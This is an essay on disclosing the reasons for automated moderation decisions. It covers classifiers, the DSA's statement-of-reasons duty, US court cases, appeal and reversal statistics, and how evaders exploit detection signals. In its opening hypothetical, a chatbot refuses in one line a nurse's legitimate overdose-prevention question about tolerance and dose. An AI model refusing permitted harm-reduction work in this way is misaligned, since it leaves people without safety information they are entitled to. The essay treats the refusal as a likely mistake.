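# Whether publishing the reasons for AI moderation decisions helps appeals and accountability or enables evasion

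## What a moderation rationale is and who reads it

Content moderation is how online services decide what people may post and who may keep an account. Large platforms do much of it with software, and AI chatbot companies make a similar decision whenever a model declines a request. A moderation rationale is any explanation of why a service restricted content, an account or a request. People disagree about how much companies should disclose. Supporters of disclosure expect fairer appeals and better-informed criticism of the platforms, while opponents expect rule-breakers to use the explanations to escape detection.

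In a hypothetical case, a nurse at an addiction clinic writes a public post for former patients and their families. She explains that tolerance to opioids falls soon after a person stops taking them, so an amount of fentanyl they survived last month may kill them today. She gives figures in micrograms and tells readers to keep naloxone, the overdose antidote, in the house. Software removes the post within a minute. She then asks a chatbot how fast tolerance falls and at what dose the danger begins. It replies in one line that it cannot help with drug doses.

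Real cases resemble hers. VICE's *Facebook Is Censoring Harm Reduction Posts That Could Save Opioid Users' Lives* reports that two overdose-prevention groups got their posts back only after a reporter contacted the company. *Pill Testing Groups Silenced by Meta and TikTok*, a statement from the Australian advocacy group AIVL, says that Facebook removed a New Zealand drug-checking service after the service warned of a dangerous stimulant that dealers were selling as MDMA. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rejected or ignored all the appeals.

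### How automated moderation works

The software that removed the nurse's post is a classifier, a model that sorts content into allowed and not allowed, or scores it for a given harm. Engineers train it on posts that people have labelled, so that it learns which patterns tend to go with a violation. For each new post it returns a score, say between 0 and 1. The platform sets thresholds so that posts with very high scores come down at once, those in the middle range go to a human reviewer, and the rest stay up.

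François and douek (2021) point out in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that much moderation targets the actor behind a post or the behaviour of an account rather than the content, and they trace this approach back to spam detection. Such moderation can mislead the person affected. Louise Vincent, who appears in the VICE story, found that she could not post her email address, apparently because it had set off a spam filter that had nothing to do with opioids.

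A chatbot's refusal to answer all or part of a request can come from the model itself or from a separate classifier. Developers train the model on sample requests and on ratings of its answers until it answers some kinds of request and declines others. The classifier checks the request or the draft answer and can block either. The user may see the same message in both cases.

A false positive is a restriction on something the rules allow, which is what the nurse believes has happened to her. A false negative is a violation that the system misses, such as a dealer's price list written in slang that is new to the classifier. A lower threshold catches more dealers but also wrongly restricts more nurses. Because violations are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can be wrong in most of its removals. For example, if a million posts mention opioids and 1,000 of them break the rules, a classifier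 that catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts removes 950 posts correctly and 9,990 by mistake.

Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft, reviewed YouTube's first figures on video removals in Nieman Lab's *Facebook and YouTube just got more transparent. What do we see?* (2018). YouTube removed 8.2 million videos in the last three months of 2017. Software had flagged 80% of them and ordinary users 4%, and three quarters were removed before anyone had watched them. In a letter in late 2018, Facebook reported that in six of the eight policy areas it measured, it had found over 95% of violating content before any user complained. The share was about 52% for hate speech and about 15% for bullying, where context matters a great deal. These figures measure who found the content first, not how many removals were mistakes.

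### Four layers of rationale

There are four different things the platform could tell the nurse, and the dispute over disclosure does not come out the same for each.

One is the published rule, the general policy text on what the service forbids. Meta's current drug policy, *Restricted Goods and Services*, bans content that gives instructions for using high-risk drugs, including fentanyl, but a note allows people to discuss the "scientific or medical merits" of those drugs. If the nurse's platform has a rule like this, both parts could seem relevant to her post, because it contains amounts and is also medical advice. She can read the whole policy and still not know which part the platform applied to her.

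In a case reason, the service states which rule it applied to an item and on what facts. For example, it might write, "We removed your post of 4 May under our rule against instructions for using high-risk drugs, because it gives an amount of fentanyl in micrograms. An automated system made this decision."

The detection signal underlying the case reason is the feature, score or threshold that made the system flag the item. For this post, it could be a drug-instruction score of 0.91 against a removal threshold of 0.85. A drug name within five words of a quantity raised the score, as did the age of her account, which she had opened that week.

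Some systems also produce a reasoning trace, the text an AI model writes while reaching its decision. If the platform had passed the post to a language model for a second review, the trace might include: "The post names fentanyl and states a dose. The author describes herself as a nurse, which I cannot confirm. Medical discussion is allowed, but a reader could follow this as directions. Remove."

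The four may not agree. Price lists also put numbers beside drug names, so the classifier may have reacted to a resemblance to drug dealing while the notice refers to instructions. The chatbot's refusal has the same four layers, none of which the nurse received: the developer's usage policy, a sentence on why this request fell under it, the score from any separate classifier, and the model's own trace.

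Any layer of a rationale can go privately to the affected person or publicly to everyone. In *Ayahuasca brew* (2022), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, considered an Instagram post about ayahuasca, a psychoactive plant brew with religious uses. Meta had removed the post without telling its author which rule it had broken. The Board published its reasons and ordered Meta to restore the post, so the user, who had received no private reason, got a public one. A private notice reaches the one person who can appeal and can include details that should not be public, but researchers see it only if the recipient shares it. Sending reasons privately does not keep them secret, because someone who posts from fifty accounts can collect fifty of them.

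### Three readers

The good-faith user wants to follow the rules or contest a mistake. The outside checker is a researcher, journalist, regulator or court examining how the platform behaves across many cases. The adversarial user intends to break the rules and adapts to avoid detection.

The adversarial user wants to evade detection by changing the form of forbidden conduct while keeping its substance. For example, Facebook's *How We Enforce Against Illicit Drug Sales* (2018) describes sellers putting their contact details inside images to avoid detection. The company developed software to read text in pictures. A dealer who reads the rule and stops selling on the platform has complied rather than evaded, which is the purpose of the rule.

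| Layer | Good-faith user | Outside checker | Adversarial user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Checks a draft against it before posting | Criticises the rule, or compares it with what the platform removes | Looks for harmful conduct that the wording leaves out |
| Case reason | Disputes the stated facts, or edits the post | Counts errors over many cases and compares groups or languages | Learns which part of a post led to its removal |
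| Detection signal | Spots a misfire, such as an alarm at any number beside a drug name | Tests the classifier for error and bias | Changes the feature and keeps the message |
| Reasoning trace | Finds the step that went wrong and supplies the missing context | Compares the written reasoning with the outcome | Learns which claims, true or false, might have changed the outcome |

The case reason is probably the most useful rationale for the nurse, because she can reply that her figures are a warning and that no reader could take them for directions. A score of 0.91 gives her little to argue with, but a dealer who can see the score can try new wordings until it drops. The platform often cannot tell which of the two is reading.

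### From secret rules to published ones

For years Facebook did not publish its detailed moderation rules. Its rulebook grew from a single page in 2008 to 15,000 words by 2013, according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom that reviewed internal training documents. Facebook usually didn't tell people which rule their removed posts had broken, and they could appeal only if they had lost a whole profile, group or page. The documents gave outsiders specific rules to criticise. In one training slide, Facebook told reviewers that its hate-speech rules protected white men but not black children, because it protected a group only if every trait that defined the group was on a protected list, and age was not.

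On 24 April 2018 Facebook published the guidelines its reviewers worked from. Lev-Ram (2018) reported in *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines* that users had previously seen only a condensed, more broadly worded version. Bickert (2018), the company's head of policy, wrote in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* that publication would help people understand where the company drew its lines and make it easier for experts and others to suggest improvements. She also announced appeals against the removal of individual posts, at first only for nudity or sexual activity, hate speech and graphic violence. A person would review each appeal, typically within 24 hours.

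*Here's What Facebook Won't Let You Post* (Lapowsky and Levy, 2018) reports that the published document ran to 27 pages and defined more than 20 offences, but that Facebook held back some details in areas such as terrorism because they might help people avoid detection. Gillespie observed in Nieman Lab that earlier leaked training material had also contained examples, tests and hard cases to show moderators how to apply the rules. Meta later confirmed, in a reply to recommendations about its drug policy, that its moderators work with detailed examples, definitions and criteria, and promised to publish more of them.

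Facebook discussed gaming, the usual word for exploiting knowledge of the rules, though not in Bickert's announcement. Haridasani reports in *Facebook Wants to Be More Transparent With Its Content Policy* that the company had kept the guidelines private because it did not want users to game the system. Bickert told reporters at a press briefing that she feared terrorist or hate groups would use the rulebook to keep moderators from noticing their posts. According to Tracy, in *Facebook publishes full internal guidelines on violence, hate speech, and nudity*, Bickert thought transparency outweighed that concern. She was judging an expected risk, before anyone could observe the effects of publication.

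Two weeks later, a group of civil-liberties organisations and academics set out what they thought every platform owed its users. *Santa Clara Principles 1.0* (Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, 2018) asked for regular figures on removals, notice to each affected user, and an appeal to a person who had no part in the original decision. The notice was to identify the content, cite the specific clause, explain how to appeal, and state whether a user, a government or an automated system had flagged the content. Of the four layers, the notice would cover the published rule and the case reason, plus the source of the detection signal but not how it works.

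Facebook replied to a coalition letter on these points in late 2018. It said that in most cases it now cited the policy a post had broken. It sent only a general notice where "concerns for safety or gaming of our policies are high", and gave sexual exploitation and terrorist propaganda as examples. It also declined to tell users how it had learned of a particular post, but the reason it gave was the confidentiality of people who report content.

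Under the revised Santa Clara Principles of 2021, companies should publish the key criteria their automated systems use and leave a notice where removed content stood, so that the public also learns of the removal. They may make exceptions to individual notice, for instance for spam, phishing and malware, if their policies set out those exceptions. The code-hosting site GitHub had asked for such an allowance during the consultation, arguing that a detailed reply to a spammer can be counterproductive because the spammer might otherwise never return to the account. By then twelve major companies had endorsed the original principles, but only Reddit had put them fully into practice, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021). The European Union has since legally required many services to provide a statement of reasons.

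### The two claims

Supporters of disclosure argue that the nurse cannot challenge the removal of her post, or fix the post, without knowing why it was removed. Researchers also need the reasons to tell an isolated mistake from one repeated ten thousand times. Because the company writes the rules, applies them and hears the appeals, a duty to explain is one of the few checks on it. If it has to write down why it removed a warning about overdoses, somebody can notice when the reason is a bad one. Supporters add that adversarial users find the limits of a filter by trial and error whatever the company publishes, so withholding reasons mostly keeps honest people uninformed.

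The case for secrecy is that the dealer can use explanations to evade moderation. Millington, who founded an online-community consultancy, argues in *Explaining The Rules vs. Explaining the Enforcement of The Rules* that companies should publish their rules but keep quiet about enforcement. When he filtered swear words in an early gaming forum, members turned to misspellings, and when he blocked those, they turned to rhymes. "Once people know the tripwires they can easily avoid them," he writes, and the harm stays the same. The nurse will read one explanation and go back to work, but a dealer has reason to collect every explanation he can get, share them, and automate the search for wording that gets through. Buyers who never asked for an explanation bear the risk, and while the platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, it can do nothing for a buyer who has died from a counterfeit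 pill.

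## The legal duty to give reasons for moderation

In the European Union, the platform that removed the nurse's post would have to tell her why. The Council of the EU (2022) and the European Parliament adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online intermediaries moderate content. Article 17 requires a statement of reasons for most restrictions on what users post. Florida and Texas passed laws with comparable duties in 2021, and the technology industry sued to block them.

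### Who owes a statement, and when

The duty falls on hosting services such as social networks, video sites and marketplaces, which store information at their users' request. Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process* that internet access providers and content delivery networks do not have to give users reasons, even if they moderate, but the smallest hosting business does. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from running an internal complaint system, so a small forum would have to tell a user why it removed their post but would not have to consider their complaint.

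A provider must give reasons when it limits the visibility of a specific item (by removing it, blocking access to it or ranking it lower), stops or cuts payments to the user, suspends or ends the service, or suspends or closes the account. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, but only if the provider acted because it considered the user's content illegal or contrary to its terms.

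According to the act's preamble, limits on visibility include shadow banning, in which a platform hides someone's posts without telling them. It is hard to decide which ranking changes count, because almost any of them makes something less visible. Husovec proposes asking whether the platform had specific items in mind. If it loads a blacklist of posts into its recommender system, it must give each author an explanation. If it starts ranking violent content lower in general, it must disclose the change publicly but doesn't have to explain it to individuals. On that reading, a platform could make the nurse's warning hard to find by ranking all drug posts lower, and it would not have to give her an explanation.

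### What the statement must contain

Article 17(3) sets the minimum content of a statement of reasons. The provider must state what it did to the content and, where relevant, for how long and in which territory. It must also give the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision", including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report or on its own investigation. It names the person who reported the content only if that is strictly necessary. Husovec describes this as a compromise between deterring abusive reports and protecting people, such as women reporting harassment, from retaliation. If software helped to detect the content or decide the case, the provider must disclose that. It must also cite the law or term it relied on, explain why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to contest the decision.

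Article 17(4) adds a standard of quality. The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and it must reasonably allow the user to make effective use of the available remedies. In practice, the nurse should be able to write a useful complaint from it. She could not do so from this notice:

> Your post goes against our Community Standards on restricted goods and services. We don't allow content that encourages dangerous activity. We use a combination of technology and human review to keep our community safe.

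She cannot tell which sentence caused the trouble or whether anyone read it, and the notice does not mention an appeal. A compliant statement might read:

> On 4 May we permanently removed your post about opioid tolerance from our service in all countries. Nobody reported the post. An automated system detected it and decided to remove it without human review. The post names fentanyl and gives amounts in micrograms. Our rule on high-risk drugs prohibits instructions for using them, and we treated those amounts as instructions on how much to take. The rule allows discussion of a drug's medical merits, but we did not classify your post as medical discussion. You can file a free complaint with us until 4 November, take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, or go to court.

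She can now reply that the amounts may be lethal, that the passage is medical advice, and that no person has looked at it yet. She has until November to complain because the act requires a complaint period of at least six months.

### Whether the duty reaches detection signals

The second notice contains a case reason, which Article 17 plainly requires. The published rule falls under Article 14, which requires providers to state their restrictions in clear language and describe their moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making. It is less clear whether the nurse could also demand the detection signal, because Article 17(3)(c) requires "information on the use made of automated means" but does not specify how much.

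A provider's duty to disclose the facts it relied on can arguably be read broadly. When a classifier decides alone, the decision is based only on a set of features and a score, so the provider might have to disclose those.

But the statement exists to make redress possible, and under Article 20(4) the platform must reverse a removal if the content is neither illegal nor against its terms. The nurse wins her appeal by showing that her post is a permitted warning, which doesn't depend on the classifier's score. The only example in Article 17(3)(c) is whether software detected the content, which concerns the software's role and not how it works. The narrower reading therefore seems better. Under it, the platform must tell her that software flagged and removed the post, and which part it considered a violation, but need not disclose the features or the threshold. Some aggregate information about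 detection does become public, because Article 15 requires all but the smaller providers to publish indicators of their tools' accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year.

A platform probably does not have to disclose a reasoning trace either, meaning the text a model produces on the way to its decision. Husovec points out that nothing in the article forbids automated statements, and he expects the biggest platforms to rely on them most. A language model could therefore write the nurse's notice. But the platform may not substitute a convenient reason for the real one, since the facts in the statement must be those it relied on. If the classifier flagged the nurse's content because it resembled a dealer's price list, a notice citing drug instructions would leave the nurse contesting the wrong reason.

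### The exception for spam

Article 17 does not require a provider to give reasons to a user whose electronic contact details it does not have. It also does not apply when the provider carries out an order from a national authority under Article 9, which has its own rules for informing the user. The only other exception, for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", is the one part of the article that addresses something like the concern about evasion.

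The preamble describes content spread by manipulating the service, for instance with bots or fake accounts, but does not explain why the people who spread it should get no reasons. One possible motive is to save the effort of sending large numbers of notices to a botnet, which would benefit nobody. Preventing evasion is at least as plausible a motive, because an operator with thousands of accounts could treat each statement of reasons as a test result and adjust the next batch.

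The exception suits operations such as scam advertising. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, describes fake accounts that scammers create to post high volumes of scam advertisements, often automatically. The Commission found that millions of deceptive advertisements had drawn billions of impressions in the EU. Meta would not owe the people behind such a campaign an explanation for taking it down.

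The exception is narrow because the content must be deceptive, high-volume and commercial all at once. Husovec gives war propaganda as an example of content that can meet the first two conditions but not the third. A platform that dismantles a coordinated propaganda network will therefore usually still owe a statement to every account holder it can contact. If a dealer sells real fentanyl from a single account, his posts are commercial but may be neither deceptive nor high-volume, in which case he is entitled to an explanation as specific as the nurse's. Article 17 also has no general exception for platforms that fear users will game the system, which was Facebook's reason in 2018 for sending some users only a general notice.

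A further difficulty arises when a filter mistakes an ordinary post for spam, as apparently happened when Louise Vincent tried to post her email address. The exception depends on what the content actually is, so an honest user in her position would still have the right to a statement of reasons if the platform removed her post. But a platform that believes the post is spam will not send one, and she may never learn that it should have.

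### Disputes over adequacy

YouTube's statements, as described in the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Complaint against Google Ireland Limited*, look much like the first of the nurse's two notices. The Berlin civil-rights organisation addressed the complaint to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, on behalf of a YouTube user in Dublin. It relies on entries from late 2024 in the public database where platforms must submit their statements. For hate speech, YouTube put a general description of what its policy bans in the explanation field and repeated it word for word in the facts field. For advertising violations, the facts field listed things Google considers in any such case, such as ad text, keywords, images and account history.

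The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte reads Article 17 as requiring both the facts of the individual case and an explanation of how they breach the cited rule. Google should therefore name the product when it removes something as a dangerous product, and identify the false part when it removes a video as misinformation. This reading is persuasive because a paragraph general enough to fit every removal under a policy cannot describe the facts of a particular case.

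The evidence is weaker than the legal argument because the exhibits on YouTube's statements come from the database, and YouTube may have told uploaders more than it filed there. According to the complaint, any difference between the two would breach the duty to file the full statements. But that would be a separate breach, and it would hurt researchers more than uploaders. Google could also cite the ban on putting personal data in the database, but a platform can usually identify the offending part of a post without naming anyone.

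The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has focused on what users can do after they receive a decision. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025), it took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that their appeal systems did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denied any breach. Even a good statement of reasons can be useless if users cannot respond to it. The nurse might learn that the platform had read her figures as instructions but be unable to explain in her appeal that they were a warning.

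Meta later offered changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that people who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files, and that the option to report illegal content will take two clicks to reach instead of 11 to 20. None of the listed commitments concerns the wording of Meta's statements of reasons.

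In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, the German journalist Ströbele Romero (2026) questions whether a text box and an attachment will be enough to overturn dubious account bans. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, told her that the group had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, and that account holders said their attempts at redress under the DSA had largely failed. Reports that users volunteer cannot be used to measure how common wrongful bans are. Dimitratou also wants Meta to disclose who will examine the new evidence and how much of the review will be automated, which matters because the act forbids platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting. It had no other open proceedings on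 Meta's content moderation or complaint channels.

### The United States and Britain

When a large platform removed or hid a user's post, Florida's law required it to send written notice within seven days with a "thorough rationale" and a "precise and thorough explanation" of how it had found the content, including any algorithms that flagged it. Article 17 appears not to require this second explanation. Florida exempted only obscene content, so a spammer could have demanded an explanation of how the filter caught his posts. Users could claim up to $100,000 in damages for each violation. Texas's law required less. Platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States had to notify the user, explain why they had removed the content and allow an appeal. Both laws also contained more contentious rules that limited what platforms could remove.

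NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, and another industry group challenged both laws. The appeals courts tested the explanation duties under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision on lawyers' advertising. The decision allows a state to require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

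In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit held that Florida's explanation duty was probably unconstitutional. It noted that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter, and that a platform could face enormous damages if a court found its explanations not thorough enough. A platform might leave posts up to avoid that risk. Four months later the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, including its notice and appeal duties, because it did not accept that they would chill the platforms' speech.

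The split between the two courts over explanations is narrower than it looks, because Florida's duty was much harsher than Texas's. They disagreed more about whether moderation is expression at all. The Eleventh Circuit treated it as editorial judgment, while the Fifth Circuit called it censorship that a state could regulate.

The Supreme Court vacated both judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the lower courts had concentrated on the main feeds of the biggest platforms, although a challenge to an entire law requires examining everything the law covers. She added that compiling a feed such as Facebook's is protected expression. On individual explanations, she said only that the lower courts must ask, for each thing the laws cover, whether the required disclosure unduly burdens expression. That left open how heavy a burden must be to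 count as undue, and whether a duty that is acceptable for a deleted video would also be acceptable for a deleted comment.

Both cases returned to the lower courts for more fact-finding, and the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to its trial court in November 2024. In September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit considered a related California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects, and in 2025 California agreed not to enforce the requirement. A notice to one user is easier to defend because it applies a rule the company has already written, although calling a post hate speech is still hardly an uncontroversial statement of fact.

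Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 relies mainly on clear terms and complaint procedures. Services must explain in their terms how they protect users from illegal content, including any proactive technology they use. They must let users complain about posts taken down as illegal, and tell them about their right to sue for breach of contract if a removal violates the service's own terms. The closest equivalent to Article 17 protects recognised news publishers. Before removing a publisher's content, the largest services must generally notify the publisher, give reasons that refer to specific terms, and allow time for a reply. The act would let the nurse complain, but it would not give her a comparable right to reasons.

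### Cost and compelled speech

The usual answer to the billion comments is that a company able to remove them automatically can also explain the removals automatically. Automation addresses the expense but makes the notices worse, because the easiest notice to generate is a copy of the policy. A specific notice requires the system to find the offending passage and connect it to the rule. Language models can now draft specific notices cheaply, which weakens the objection, although a fluent draft may not match what triggered the classifier.

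Small companies have a better case for lighter requirements. Husovec warns that uncertainty about what counts as a visibility restriction will be costly until it is resolved, since Article 17 binds even micro-businesses. He agrees to a limited extent that a user's procedural rights should depend on the severity of the measure, with a full process for closing an account and much less for labelling a post. The phrase "reasonably possible" in Article 17(4) already gives regulators some room to expect less from a two-person web host than from YouTube.

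The free-speech objection is that a company exercises editorial judgment when it removes a post, and that officials who can demand a justification for every removal can punish the judgments they dislike. Vague standards such as "thorough" make this easier, because nobody can know in advance what a court will accept. Supporters reply that the duty by itself still lets a platform enforce its terms, as long as it tells the user which term it applied. The preamble to the DSA presents the statement of reasons as a safeguard for freedom of expression, meaning the user's rather than the platform's.

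In an opinion in *Moody* that two other justices joined, Justice Samuel Alito observed that many platforms were already sending similar explanations under the DSA, and suggested that the lower courts might consider whether this had chilled their speech in Europe. If the burden of explaining removals leads companies to leave posts up, the effect might appear in European moderation figures from after 2023. The comparison would be more useful for judging the Texas law than Florida's, because the DSA has no equivalent to Florida's damages of $100,000 for a single badly explained removal, although it lets the Commission fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

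## Whether reasons help people appeal

Article 17 requires a statement of reasons mainly so that users can challenge decisions. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. A person can contest a decision only if she knows what it was and why the platform made it.
2. A specific reason lets her aim her appeal at the fact, or the reading of the rule, that she thinks is wrong.
3. Well-aimed appeals correct more mistakes than vague ones.

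If all three hold, a platform that gives specific reasons will correct more of its mistakes.

### Appealing without knowing the reason

People do appeal even when they know little about why a platform acted. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Many of these users had probably received only a vague explanation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites several studies of the EU's public database of statements, which found that platforms mostly refer to their terms of service without specifying the provision.

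Users can file an appeal without knowing the reason for a moderation decision, but they need the reason to argue that the decision was wrong. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) makes this point in its complaint about YouTube, which alleges that users often cannot tell why they lost a post or an account, and that those who ask for more detail frequently get none or wait a long time.

A prominent link to the appeals process may help people appeal more than a good explanation does, because a user has to know that the platform restricted her and that she can appeal. Someone whose posts a platform has quietly hidden knows neither. Few people seem to know about the out-of-court dispute bodies, which review platform decisions independently but cannot bind the platform. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an unofficial tally of the platforms' own reports, counts 14,989 disputes taken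 to these bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, calling them "Europe's best-kept-secret". The Centre received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months, and it has suggested ways for Pinterest to tell users about dispute bodies more clearly.

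### How often platforms reverse themselves

The largest platforms now report complaints on a common EU template. Their first harmonised reports came out in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025, and most published another round in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Maynard calculates from the February reports that platforms reversed, fully or partly, 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome, or 39.1%. The rates for individual services vary enormously:

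| Service | Internal complaints, July to December 2025 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | Not disclosed |

TikTok's rate is almost five times YouTube's, but YouTube's rate changed so much in six months that the gap is doubtful evidence that YouTube gets more decisions right the first time or that TikTok listens more carefully to its users. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube received 489,532 complaints in the previous six months, not counting advertising. It reversed 247,357 decisions and upheld 193,764, a reversal rate of 56%. Half a year later, it reported fourteen times as many complaints and a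 reversal rate of 9.6%.

Advertising doesn't account for the change. YouTube received another 1.7 million complaints about ads in the first half of 2025, but it reversed 36% of the ad decisions it reviewed, so including them would still leave the overall reversal rate at about 40%. The most likely explanation is that YouTube changed what it counts as a complaint. TikTok's removal total also jumped, from about 27.8 million in the first half of the year to 112 million in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, while its EU audience grew by only about 5%.

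The two companies' users may also be appealing against different kinds of decisions. Google says that most of YouTube's reversals in early 2025 lifted limits on advertising income, and that it encourages creators to appeal against such limits. TikTok relies more on software. Trujillo and colleagues found that 91% of its statements of reasons described fully automated handling, which may leave more mistakes for appeals to correct.

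But YouTube's automated moderation appears to be wrong more often than TikTok's, judging by the companies' own figures. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% and YouTube reported 86% for user content, where precision is the share of items marked as violations that really are violations. If reversal rates tracked mistakes, YouTube's should be higher than TikTok's. The companies may define precision differently, which is one reason Trujillo and colleagues urge caution in comparing platforms. They found problems in the reporting of all eight platforms they examined.

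### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who believe they did nothing wrong, or who have money at stake, are more likely to appeal. On Google Shopping, users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated decisions in the first half of 2025, and Google overturned the decision in 71% of the appeals it closed. The overturned decisions made up less than 0.05% of all automated decisions. Neither the 71% nor the 0.05% is the real error rate, because a merchant whose listing was wrongly rejected may post it again instead of appealing.

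A platform can be highly accurate and still reverse a large share of the decisions that users appeal. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. At that rate, a platform that removed 1,000 posts, each from a different user, would be wrong about eight. If six of those eight users appealed, along with seven of the 992 who did break the rules, and the platform decided every appeal correctly, it would reverse six of 13 removals, or 46%.

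This doesn't fully reconcile TikTok's numbers. Reversing 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints means about 7 million reversals in half a year. That is about 2.8% of the 259 million actions TikTok reported taking on its own initiative in the same months, more than three times the 0.8% error rate implied by 99.2% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure covers an earlier period and only removals, but it is a reason not to treat 99.2% as the accuracy of all TikTok's moderation.

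A reversed decision may have been reasonable when it was made, for example if a seller later sends in a licence that the platform had never seen. Google counts a decision as reversed whether the appellant supplied new information or a reviewer simply looked again. It has a separate category, "decision omitted", which includes cases where a creator fixes the problem herself. If the nurse deleted her figures to get her post back, a platform that counted this way would not record a reversal or a mistake.

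Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives a more direct estimate of the company's mistakes. Meta estimates that it removed less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram worldwide, and less than 0.1% incorrectly. Both percentages are shares of everything people posted, so if both were close to their upper limits, about one removal in ten would have been a mistake.

### Appeals without a record

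Even an appeal that addresses the right issue fails if the reviewer cannot see the post. The largest source of evidence on this problem is Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute body based in Dublin. It started with a one-time grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board and now charges social media companies a fee for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*.

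When the centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision, which favours the user without settling whether the content broke the rules. The centre can sometimes use the user's link to view content that the platform has left up, but this doesn't work for deleted posts.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible, and made more than 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. It decided 7,378 cases (72%) by default. It saw the content in only 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those (59%).

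The 59% figure is a poor guide to wrongful removals because most of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them. The centre overturned 63% of those decisions. It overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions to remove a user's own content. The rate was higher, 65 out of 100, for removals under rules on restricted goods and services, which cover posts about drugs, such as the nurse's post. Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025) gives an example from the centre's first report, a Cypriot Facebook group on prescription drugs that the centre said should be allowed to discuss medical issues.

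The centre overturned 35% of account suspensions, but this figure is based on fewer than 150 decisions out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Platforms may have sent the cases that were easiest to find or defend, so the rate for the rest could be quite different. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

The centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules before a suspension. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, or send the text of the user's profile instead. If a company cannot find the post for which it closed an account, it is doubtful that its original notice told the user exactly what she did. The Oversight Board will review Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

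A Romanian user challenged TikTok's suspension of an account for hate speech in March 2025. TikTok sent the post to the centre in May, and the centre found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok then restored the post and removed the strike against the account, as the centre recommended. Had TikTok not sent the post, a default decision would also have favoured the user, but it would have given TikTok no reason to think it had made a mistake.

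Default decisions also inflate users' success rates at dispute bodies. If the centre's defaults count as wins, users won 88% of its decisions. Maynard reports that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, and suggests either that stronger cases are more likely to reach this stage or that platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. Missing records probably explain much of this high rate.

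Another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, had a similar experience. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. In disputes over restricted content that platforms were expected to supply, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. It rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases with a substantive legal review. Eder, Russo and their colleagues work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in showing that dispute bodies are useful. Their figures are still more informative than a single success rate because they separate decisions on the merits from decisions on missing information.

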